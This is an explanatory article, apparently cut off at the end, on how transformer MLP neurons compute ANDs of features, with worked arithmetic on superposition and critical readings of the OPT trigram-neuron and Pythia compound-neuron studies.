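# How transformer MLP layers compute ANDs of features, from trigram neurons to the limits of capacity

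## How a single neuron can compute an AND

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Many of these predictions depend on two things being true at once. "Jordan" could be a country, a river or one of many people, and "Michael" alone could also refer to many people. "Michael Jordan" usually means the basketball player, so words about basketball become more likely after his name. Logicians call this a conjunction, or boolean AND, which is true only when both of its parts are true.

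Much of the combining happens in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, each of which contains thousands of simple units called neurons. A single neuron can compute one AND with one line of arithmetic. But a language has far more useful pairs of words than any layer has neurons, so either most pairs have no neuron or each neuron has to handle several pairs.

### How two words meet at one position

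A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At each token's position, the model keeps one activation vector, a list of D numbers. D is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. The vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

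Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, averages the vectors there with those weights, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the current position. MLP layers process every position separately (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*), so an MLP layer at the position of "Jordan" has no access to "Michael" until a head has moved that information there. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) defines a transformer layer as attention followed by a function applied to each position separately. The Pythia models, a family of open research models from EleutherAI, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so their MLP layers can use information from other positions only if heads in earlier layers have moved it.

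A head multiplies what it moves by its own matrix, so the copy at the new position differs from the original. "The previous token is Michael" therefore points in a different direction from "this token is Michael", and "Michael Jordan" leaves a different sum from "Jordan Michael". *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as binding, a term from an older tradition of computing with long vectors. Heads can also deliver information about more than a neighbouring word. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that some first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, add up a roughly linear summary of the surrounding text, and that one neuron uses that summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. One input to an AND may therefore be a fact about the whole passage,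 such as that it is in German.

Once both facts are in the same vector h, the MLP layer updates it as follows:

h_new = h + W_out · σ(W_in · γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

Here γ rescales the vector to a standard size. W_in has d rows, one for each neuron, and d is typically four times D. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of γ(h) and adds its own bias, a constant from b_in. Then σ acts on each of the d results separately, and W_out turns them back into a vector of length D. Equivalently, each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Apart from the rescaling, σ is the only nonlinear part of the formula, and the AND depends on it.

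### The gate

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without committing to any. The paper writes the activation vector as h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. Most of the features here are either on or off, so their xᵢ is 1 or 0.

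Take x₁ for "the previous token is Michael" and x₂ for "this token is Jordan", and suppose that the directions all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. A neuron whose input weights are W₁ + W₂ then has the weighted sum x₁ + x₂, whatever other features are on. The simplest common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. With a bias of −1, the neuron computes

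ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and this is exactly the AND of the two features. The last column of the table keeps the same weights but weakens the bias to −0.5.

| x₁ (Michael) | x₂ (Jordan) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives the AND of r features as ReLU(x₁ + … + xᵣ − (r − 1)). If all r features are on, the sum is r and the output is 1. If any feature is off, the sum is at most r − 1 and the output is 0. A detector for "New York Times" would need r = 3 and a bias of −2.

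With the weaker bias, the neuron is active whenever at least one feature is on, so it computes an OR. Knittel and colleagues describe GPT-2's MLP neurons this way, with a less negative bias for OR, a more negative bias for AND, and a negative weight for NOT. For instance, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 1 only when the first feature is on and the second is off.

The OR is less tidy than the AND because its output is three times as large when both features are on as when only one is. To get an OR that is exactly 0 or 1, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* uses two ReLU steps, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)). A transformer can skip the outer ReLU, because a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with an output weight of −1 and an output bias of 1, adds the same value to the residual stream.

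### GELU and gated layers

GPT-2 and the Pythia models replace ReLU with a smoother function, GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With GELU, the AND gate outputs 0.84 when both features are on, 0 when only one is on and −0.16 when neither is. Larger input weights bring it closer to an exact AND. Multiplying the input weights and the bias by 4 and dividing the output weight by 4 changes the three values to 1, 0 and 0, to four decimal places. In a 2023 series of posts on how a model recalls athletes' sports, Google DeepMind's interpretability team treats GELU as a soft ReLU that can still serve as a reasonable AND gate.

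Many recent models have gated MLP layers, in which every neuron has two sets of input weights. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) writes the hidden layer of such an MLP as σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ax), where x is the input vector, G and A are the two weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a neuron's row of G picks out x₁ and its row of A picks out x₂, the neuron computes σ(x₁) · x₂. When σ is ReLU and the features are 0 or 1, this equals x₁x₂, which is their AND, and the neuron needs no bias. With SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a common alternative, the neuron gives 0.73 when both features are on and exactly 0 otherwise, so the output weight only has to correct for a constant factor.

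The product applies no threshold to the neuron's reading of x₂, a weakness that the ReLU gate can avoid. If x₂ is off but the reading is 0.2 for some other reason, that 0.2 contributes proportionally to the output whenever x₁ is on.

### Why adding is not enough

Could a model do without the gate and simply add up evidence from each word? For some pairs it could, but not in general, and the proof takes four names. Google DeepMind's posts use Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball; nothing follows about a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan. Suppose that a model gives each name a score f(first name) + g(surname) and that "basketball" wins when the score is above a threshold t. The right answers require:

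- f(Michael) + g(Jordan) > t
- f(Tim) + g(Duncan) > t
- f(Michael) + g(Duncan) ≤ t
- f(Tim) + g(Jordan) ≤ t

The first two lines together imply that f(Michael) + f(Tim) + g(Jordan) + g(Duncan) is more than 2t. This is a contradiction, because the last two lines imply that the same sum is at most 2t.

The argument holds however complicated f and g are and however wide the vector is. It applies to any linear readout of a residual stream that holds only the sum of the two tokens' contributions, which is roughly the state of the "Jordan" position after a head has copied "Michael" there. Comparing the "basketball" score with the "baseball" score instead of with a fixed threshold doesn't help, because the difference of two additive scores is also additive.

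Google DeepMind turns the same idea into a measurement, the non-linear excess. Let A stand for "the first name is Michael" and B for "the surname is Jordan", and let E be a neuron's average activation in each of the four cases:

excess = E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

If the two words contribute separately, the terms cancel and the excess is 0. For an exact AND, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an exact OR, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

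The proof also shows that no single ReLU neuron can be strongly active for both real players and weakly active for both invented ones, because its weighted sum is additive and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. With a weight of 1 on each of the four names and a bias of −1, the neuron computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), so it responds equally to Tim Jordan and Michael Jordan. Two neurons, one for each player, solve the problem. A single gated neuron can also solve it if one set of weights computes Michael minus Tim and the other computes Jordan minus Duncan. With SiLU, the products are 0.73 and 0.27 for the real players and −0.73 and −0.27 for the invented ones, so the sign separates real from invented. This solution depends on there being only two players and does not extend to a thousand.

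Attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, make the kind of error that the proof predicts. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues analyzed one-layer models of this kind and traced their predictions to skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". At token B, a head attends back to an earlier token A and raises the probability that C comes next. One part of the head sets how strongly B attends to A, and a separate part sets how A affects each candidate C. The effect has the factored form f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C), and neither factor depends on both B and C.

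Now let A be "keep". A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This is the same problem as with the four names. With A fixed, the head's effect is p(B) · q(C), where both factors are positive, so its logarithm is an additive score, log p(B) + log q(C). Here "in" and "at" take the place of the first names, and "mind" and "bay" take the place of the surnames. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such bugs in the heads' weights, but guessed that the model was still better off on balance. Other parts of the network can correct some of these errors. A second head could take over one of the two phrases. The direct path from B's embedding to the output could also push "bay" down after "in", but it would do so even in texts without "keep".

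A one-layer attention-only model is additive in its tokens only while its attention weights stay fixed. When the model runs, tokens compete for each head's attention, so one token can change the effect of another, and the four-name proof does not strictly apply to the whole model. But this competition is an awkward way to store thousands of unrelated pairs, whereas an MLP neuron can store a new pair through a change to its own weights.

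### More features than dimensions

The gate above relied on directions at right angles, and a vector of D numbers has room for only D of those. If a model represents m features, with m larger than D, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add to the reading of one feature. Interference stays tolerable under sparsity, when only a few of the possible features are active on any one input.

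Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. It kept all five when the features were sparse enough, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

We number the corners of the pentagon in order, so that 2 and 5 are the neighbours of 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, while directions two corners apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. We read feature 1 by taking the dot product of the vector with direction 1, subtracting 0.31, and applying a ReLU.

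| Features that are on | Raw reading of feature 1 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0 |

When only one feature is on at a time, the reading is perfect up to a constant factor, because the negative bias removes the interference. When two are on, the reading can show feature 1 when it is absent or miss it when it is present. This matters less the sparser the features are. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in 81 per cent of cases. If each is on one time in a hundred, that happens in about one in a thousand inputs, and a network can represent three extra features with very little error.

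Features interfere much less in a high-dimensional space than in the plane. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a model can store many more than 1,000 features with only slight interference between any two. But these small errors add up in an AND gate, which is at its threshold when one of its two features is on. Suppose that five other features are active and that each overlaps by 0.03 with both of the gate's directions. They add 0.3 to the sum, so "Michael" alone now produces ReLU(1.3 − 1) = 0.3 instead of 0. A gate with a more negative bias and a doubled output, 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), gives 0 here. When both features are on, it still outputs between 0.4 and 1.6 if the interference is between −0.3 and 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination of large weights and negative biases in the Pythia models as a sign of superposition.

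A layer can run out of neurons as well as dimensions. The naive solution in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses one neuron for each pair of features, so m features need m(m − 1)/2 neurons. For 1,000 features that is 499,500 neurons, while an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072. Computation in superposition means computing more new features in a layer than it has neurons, with each feature spread over many neurons. The paper proves that a layer can make every pairwise AND readable in this way if few enough features are active at once.

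In such a layer, a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Observations like this led many researchers in 2022 and 2023 to study learned directions instead of neurons, especially those of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into a longer list of rarely active features. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. This makes it reasonable to ask what individual neurons do, even if a neuron still contributes to more than one feature.

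### Two meanings of "trigram neuron"

Researchers use the term "trigram neuron" for two kinds of neuron. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which examines Meta's OPT models, uses it for a neuron that detects a specific sequence of three tokens. All three tokens are part of the input, so an ideal version is the AND gate with r = 3, and attention heads have to bring in the two earlier tokens. This definition doesn't specify how the neuron affects the prediction.

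In the other usage, the neuron detects two tokens and raises the probability of a third through its output vector. If that vector points along the direction that the final matrix uses to score "Times", the neuron raises the logit of "Times" whenever it activates. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studies neurons that continue sequences in this way in German text. A set of such neurons can implement a two-token lookup, which maps an ordered pair of tokens to a next token or some other label. No sum of the two tokens' separate effects can reproduce this mapping.

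A neuron that predicts the third token of a trigram is active one position before a neuron that detects the whole trigram can be. In "New York Times", the predicting neuron is active at "York", while the detecting neuron can only become active at "Times", when all three tokens are in the input.

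## Counting neurons that detect two- and three-token sequences in OPT models

An AND gate for three tokens is easy to write down, but trained models don't necessarily contain one. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Elena Voita, Javier Ferrando and Christoforos Nalmpantis looked for neurons that behave like such gates, counting those in Meta's OPT models that are active almost only on a few particular tokens or trigrams.

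The OPT models in the study have 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B and 66B parameters. They all use ReLU, which makes it easy to tell when a neuron is on, because its output is exactly 0 whenever it is off. A GELU neuron almost never outputs exactly 0, so a researcher would have to choose a cutoff. However, the count ignores the size of an activation, so an output of 0.01, which might be interference, counts as much as an output of 5.

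Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than five million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, math problems and code. They needed only a single GPU because they loaded one layer at a time and recorded only which neurons were on. If a neuron was on at "Times" in "New York Times", they recorded the trigram, the bigram "York Times" and the single token "Times" as triggers for that neuron.

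### The 95 per cent test

A neuron has to pass three steps to count as a trigram detector:

1. Count how many different trigrams it takes to account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations. The number must be between 1 and 50.
2. Select the trigrams that reliably turn the neuron on, which means that it is on at least 95 per cent of the times they occur.
3. Check that these reliable trigrams together account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations.

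Take an invented neuron that is on 1,000 times in the whole dataset.

| Trigram | Times it occurs | Times the neuron is on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| New York Post | 270 | 262 | 97% |
| New York City | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| All others | many | 20 | near 0% |

"New York Times" and "New York Post" account for 955 of the 1,000 activations, or 95.5 per cent, so the neuron passes the first step with two trigrams. "New York City" is not a reliable trigger, but the other two are, so the reliable trigrams still account for 95.5 per cent of the activations and the neuron passes.

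The result can change if the neuron responds differently to only a few occurrences. If it were on for only 250 of the 270 occurrences of "New York Post", the rate would drop to 93 per cent and the second step would reject that trigram. The neuron would then fail, because "New York Times" alone accounts for only about 70 per cent of the remaining activations.

The thresholds for single tokens are the same, but a neuron must have 1 to 5 triggers to count. For bigrams, the paper reports only the first step, the number of bigrams that account for a neuron's activations, and doesn't count detectors separately.

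### What the counts show

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons (64 layers of 36,864). Most of the detectors respond to several forms of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Together, the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, but no single layer covers more than about 1,500. Each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not.

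Larger models have more token detectors. In models below 13 billion parameters, the number per layer rises with depth and then falls. Models with 13 billion or more have many token detectors from the first layer. These counts cover only the first half of each network, where neurons are active much less often than in the second half.

The bigram and trigram results follow the same pattern. In larger models, fewer bigrams or trigrams account for a typical neuron's activations. The number of trigram detectors also grows with model size, and each layer again covers mostly new trigrams. The number of trigrams that have a detector jumps sharply at 30 billion parameters, with no similar jump for single tokens. The paper charts these results and describes the trends but doesn't give totals.

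Voita and colleagues take the jump as a sign that large models can represent new families of features. But a test with fixed thresholds can also make gradual improvement look like a jump, because a neuron whose rate rises from 94 to 96 per cent is newly included in the count. A histogram of the rates at each model size would show whether many neurons were already close to the threshold at 13 billion parameters.

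The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, as its neurons are not selective for particular tokens or sequences. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalization after the attention and MLP layers instead of before them. The authors suspect that this is the cause. If so, the number of detectors depends on architectural details as well as model size.

Many neurons in the first half of the other models never activated. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent stayed at 0 on a larger dataset of over 20 million tokens. Some of these "dead" neurons may detect sequences too rare to appear in the data, so the count of sequence-detecting neurons could be too low.

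The authors suggest that a model gives some sequences their own neurons because early layers deal with shallow patterns, which are few enough to list, while later layers deal with a much larger number of finer meanings. This is plausible for the 50,000 single tokens in the vocabulary but less so for trigrams, since there are 125 trillion possible ones.

### Detectors that suppress their own trigger

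The study also examined the outputs of token detectors. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Earlier work had looked at the highest-scoring tokens, which the neuron promotes. Voita and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring tokens and found that these often included the tokens that activate the neuron.

One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model detects "weather" in four spellings. It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself. Another detects "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school". More than 80 per cent of the token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them.

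This makes sense because the residual stream at "weather" starts as that word's embedding and must end as a prediction of the next token, which is rarely "weather" again. A detector can help remove the current word and predict the next token at the same time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) compares early neurons, which respond to short sequences, to sensory neurons. It compares late neurons, which promote or suppress tokens, to motor neurons. The OPT detectors seem to do some of both, although the scores don't include the effects of later layers on a neuron's output.

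Predicting "patterns" after "weather" does not require an AND, because one token is enough. A trigram detector with the same kind of output vector would use three tokens to predict a fourth. The paper does not report how often trigram detectors suppress their triggers.

### Detecting a sequence is not the same as computing it

A neuron can pass this test without computing an AND, because the test only establishes when the neuron is on. An earlier layer may have computed the AND and written the result to the residual stream, so that the neuron only copies it. Or the neuron may respond to the last token alone, if that token nearly always follows the same two words.

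Suppose that "Emirates" is a single token that occurs 200 times, 192 of them after "United Arab". A neuron that responds only to "Emirates" activates all 200 times. "United Arab Emirates" accounts for 96 per cent of those activations and always activates the neuron, so the neuron would be counted as a trigram detector even though it uses no information about "United" or "Arab".

Rare tokens create a bigger problem. A token that occurs at most 50 times in the data can end at most 50 different trigrams. A neuron that detects only this token is on for all of them, and they account for all of its activations, so it passes the trigram test whatever the preceding tokens are. In five million tokens of text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each token occurs 100 times on average, and since a few very common tokens make up much of the text, many others must occur fewer than 50 times. The three steps don't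 exclude neurons that also pass the token test. They also set no minimum number of occurrences, so a neuron that happens to be on for 30 trigrams that each occur once would pass too.

Some of the neurons in the trigram count are therefore probably token detectors. They are unlikely to explain the whole jump at 30 billion parameters, because the number of detected tokens doesn't jump there, but they make the absolute number of trigram detectors hard to interpret.

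An experimenter could separate the possibilities by changing the words. For a two-token sequence such as "Los Angeles", they could present both words, each word with a different partner, and neither word. They would then calculate the non-linear excess that Google DeepMind's team uses, both on the neuron's weighted sum and on its output after the ReLU. In the table, x₁ stands for "the previous token is Los", x₂ for "this token is Angeles", and x₁₂ for an AND of the two that an earlier layer has already computed.

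| What the neuron does | Weighted sum with bias | Both words | Only "Angeles" | Only "Los" | Neither | Excess before ReLU | Excess after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an earlier AND | x₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the last token | x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that computes the AND itself receives separate contributions from the two words, which interact only through its ReLU. If the neuron copies an earlier result, the interaction is already present in its input. In a real model the numbers would be less clean, because the rescaling step before the MLP depends on the whole vector and so mixes the contributions slightly. Testing trigrams would also require varying all three tokens, which gives eight combinations instead of four.

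A second check would be to replace the output of all earlier MLP layers with its average over other text and see whether the neuron still turns on for "Los Angeles". If it does, the earlier MLP layers did not compute the AND, though an attention head might have, because how strongly a head attends can depend on both tokens. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* used a related intervention in a Pythia model, replacing a neuron's activation with its average and tracing the effect through later neurons.

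Voita and colleagues recorded activations on ordinary text and inspected output weights, which was enough for their aim of surveying whole models with little compute. They ran neither experiment. They did find that each layer's detectors cover mostly new trigrams, whereas the same trigrams should recur from layer to layer if detectors often copied other detectors in earlier layers. This is only weak evidence that the neurons compute the ANDs themselves, because a neuron could also copy an AND that an earlier layer had spread over several neurons, none of which would pass the test.

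### Selectivity in larger models

More recent work supports the idea that larger models have more specialized neurons, but finds that these make up a smaller share of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from the OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same set of about ten million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as one shared "Rosetta neuron" when each was the other's closest match.

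The number of shared neurons grows roughly as N^α, where N is the number of neurons in a model and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many shared ones, and the proportion that are shared falls by half or more. The pattern disappears in untrained networks. It also disappears when the researchers scramble the order of one model's activations, so it is not simply a result of having more neurons to match.

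To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the direction of every token in the vocabulary. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few tokens' similarities are far from the rest. The average kurtosis rises with model size for shared neurons and stays near 0 for the others. One shared neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters almost perfectly picked out the JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages.

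They explain the trend with a model of how a network might divide limited capacity. The feature with rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Its isolation, sᵣ, is the strength of that feature in its best neuron divided by the strength of everything else there. The network chooses the values of sᵣ to maximize

Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm makes a first improvement in a feature's isolation worth more than a later one. The best solution is

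sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for all other features.

The cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network. Features more important than the cutoff become more cleanly isolated as N grows, while the rest stay mixed together. An exponent of 0.6 would correspond to β of about 1.7, but the researchers did not measure β separately, so the observed exponent is only a weak test of the model.

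If this account also applies to token sequences, a larger model should have dedicated neurons for more of the useful ones, as Voita and colleagues found, but still have none for many less useful ones. The 2026 study doesn't test this directly, because it measures selectivity by the tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses, not by the sequence that activates it. Its shared neurons also appear throughout the network, not only in the first half, and it doesn't distinguish computing an AND from copying one. But if most neurons in a large model are unselective, a count of single-neuron detectors will miss many of the sequences the model recognizes. Gurnee and colleagues had already found such a case in a Pythia model, where three neurons that each respond to many sequences jointly identify "social security".

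## Two-word compounds in Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues found the three "social security" neurons by starting with phrases, whereas Voita and colleagues started with neurons and recorded which sequences activate each one. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word compounds, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", and looked for the neurons that best identify each one. This search can find a compound even if no single neuron is devoted to it. They ran it on seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters (12,288 MLP neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288).

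### Probes that use only k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is positive. In a k-sparse probe, at most k of the weights are nonzero, so a probe with k = 1 applies a cutoff to one neuron's activation, and a probe with k = 3 applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of up to three.

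Choosing the neurons is difficult because one layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 of them, which gives about 92 billion possible sets of three. A fast method ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top k and fits a classifier to those. Gurnee and colleagues also tried an exact search over a shortlist of 50 neurons, which did only slightly better.

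The choice of negative examples determines what a good score means. The researchers began with the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test portion of the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped any pair in which one word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, and then picked compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For "social security", the data consisted of 24-token passages with three kinds of ending:

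- up to 2,000 that end in "social security"
- up to 4,000 that end in "social" and some other word
- up to 4,000 that end in some other word and "security"

The probe uses only the activations at the last token. This design avoids the "Emirates" problem, because a neuron that responds to "security" alone also responds to thousands of negative examples.

Gurnee and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds):

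F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With the full 10,000 passages, a neuron that responds only to "security" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2,000/6,000, so its F1 is 0.5. A score near 1 requires information about both words.

For every compound, the researchers found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these negatives. They give the compound scores only as a plot against k, but they list averages over all tested features, which also include grammar, programming languages and facts about people. With the exact search, the average F1 rises from 0.83 at k = 1 to 0.88 at k = 4 and 0.90 at k = 8. Randomly chosen neurons score 0.57 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 8.

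The compound scores hardly depend on model size, whereas larger models need fewer neurons to identify a programming language. The 21 compounds are all very common, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn them. The OPT study found more trigram detectors in larger models, but the additional detectors could be for rarer sequences, so the two results may not conflict.

### Three neurons for one compound

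The near-perfect single neurons were much less specific on ordinary text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model distinguishes "prime factors" from the probe's negative examples, but it also responds to many unrelated sequences, including "International Coven". On ten billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have described it as a neuron for a few German words.

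For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer. Each usually activates more on the compound than on pairs that share just one of its words, but each also responds to other inputs, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They give similar examples for all 21 compounds, from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. Layer 0 can't combine words in these models, because its MLP receives only the current token.

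A small invented example shows why the sum works. Suppose that each neuron is a ReLU AND gate with a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on each of these words:

- Neuron A: "social" or "prime" as the previous word, "security" or "factors" as the current word
- Neuron B: "social" or "credit", then "security" or "card"
- Neuron C: "social" or "living", then "security" or "room"

| Last two words | A | B | C | Sum |
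|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| credit card | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| prime security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| social media | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single neuron identifies "social security", but a cutoff of 2 on the sum of the neurons' outputs does. The sum works even if one neuron responds more strongly to another compound. If A's weights on "prime" and "factors" were 1.5, A would output 2 for "prime factors" and only 1 for "social security", but the sum would still be higher for "social security" (3) than for "prime factors" (2).

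The rows for "social factors" and "prime security" show a drawback of sharing a neuron between compounds. By the four-name proof, a ReLU neuron that is on for both "social security" and "prime factors" must also be on for at least one of these mixed pairs. A neuron with equal weights that handles 100 compounds with no words in common is on for all 10,000 combinations of their first and second words, and no choice of weights can reduce this below 5,050. Thousands of these combinations are meaningless. The other neurons in the sum must outweigh the responses to them, and can do so if each shares "social security" with a different set of compounds.

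Compounds are especially suitable for this kind of sharing because only one two-word sequence can end at a given position, so two compounds are never on together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between a pair of features. In alternating interference, one feature is on and the network must identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are on and the network must distinguish this from one feature at a higher strength. A threshold removes much of the alternating interference but little of the simultaneous interference, which two compounds can never cause.

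The paper presents the three neurons as the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. Strictly, superposition means having more features than neurons, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study didn't try to demonstrate this. Gurnee and colleagues argue for it indirectly. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, probably has information about more people than it has MLP neurons (about 5 million), and most of those people's names take at least two tokens. So some neurons are probably shared, but the argument doesn't show how many features any particular layer computes.

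They also tested whether neurons are meaningful units by comparing them with directions in a random basis, each of which mixes all the neurons. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons for a compound identified it better than the 50 best random directions. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the 50 also scored well. The probe's error, measured with a loss that rewards a wide margin, fell as k increased up to a point, after which adding neurons made no difference. The researchers suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound, which could be well above three.

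### Large weights and negative biases

The study's other evidence comes from the neurons' weights. An AND gate needs a negative bias so that one word alone does not turn it on. Gurnee and colleagues argue that superposition requires larger weights and a more negative bias, and illustrate this with features on a circle.

Take n features, only one of which is on at a time, and store them in two dimensions as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. One ReLU neuron then reads each feature. It must output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the two neighbours, which requires

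α² · (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² · cos(2π/n)

where b is the bias. As n grows, neighbouring points on the circle get closer in angle, so the radius has to increase to keep them apart, and the bias has to cancel a larger overlap.

| Features on the circle | Weight norm α | Bias b | Norm × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 | −17.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

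(The formula that the paper gives for the product is actually the bias alone. The correct product also falls as n grows, so the argument is unaffected.)

The researchers then calculated the product for every MLP neuron in all seven Pythia models. Early layers, more than later ones, had the large weights and negative biases expected from the argument. The researchers concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest.

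This is suggestive at best, as they acknowledge. The circle has one neuron per feature, so it models how a narrow vector stores many features, not how a few neurons compute many features. They also say that something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

An ordinary AND gate with larger weights could also produce this pattern. If the words' directions are again at right angles, a gate that handles only "social security", with its weights and bias multiplied by 4 to make its GELU sharper, has a weight norm of 5.7 and a bias of −4, so their product is −22.6. That is more extreme than the product for a neuron that shares 100 compounds, which is −14.1 (with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, its norm is 14.1). The pattern is therefore reasonable evidence that early neurons apply thresholds to combinations of inputs, but weaker evidence that they share the work of detecting compounds.

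### What a good probe score leaves open

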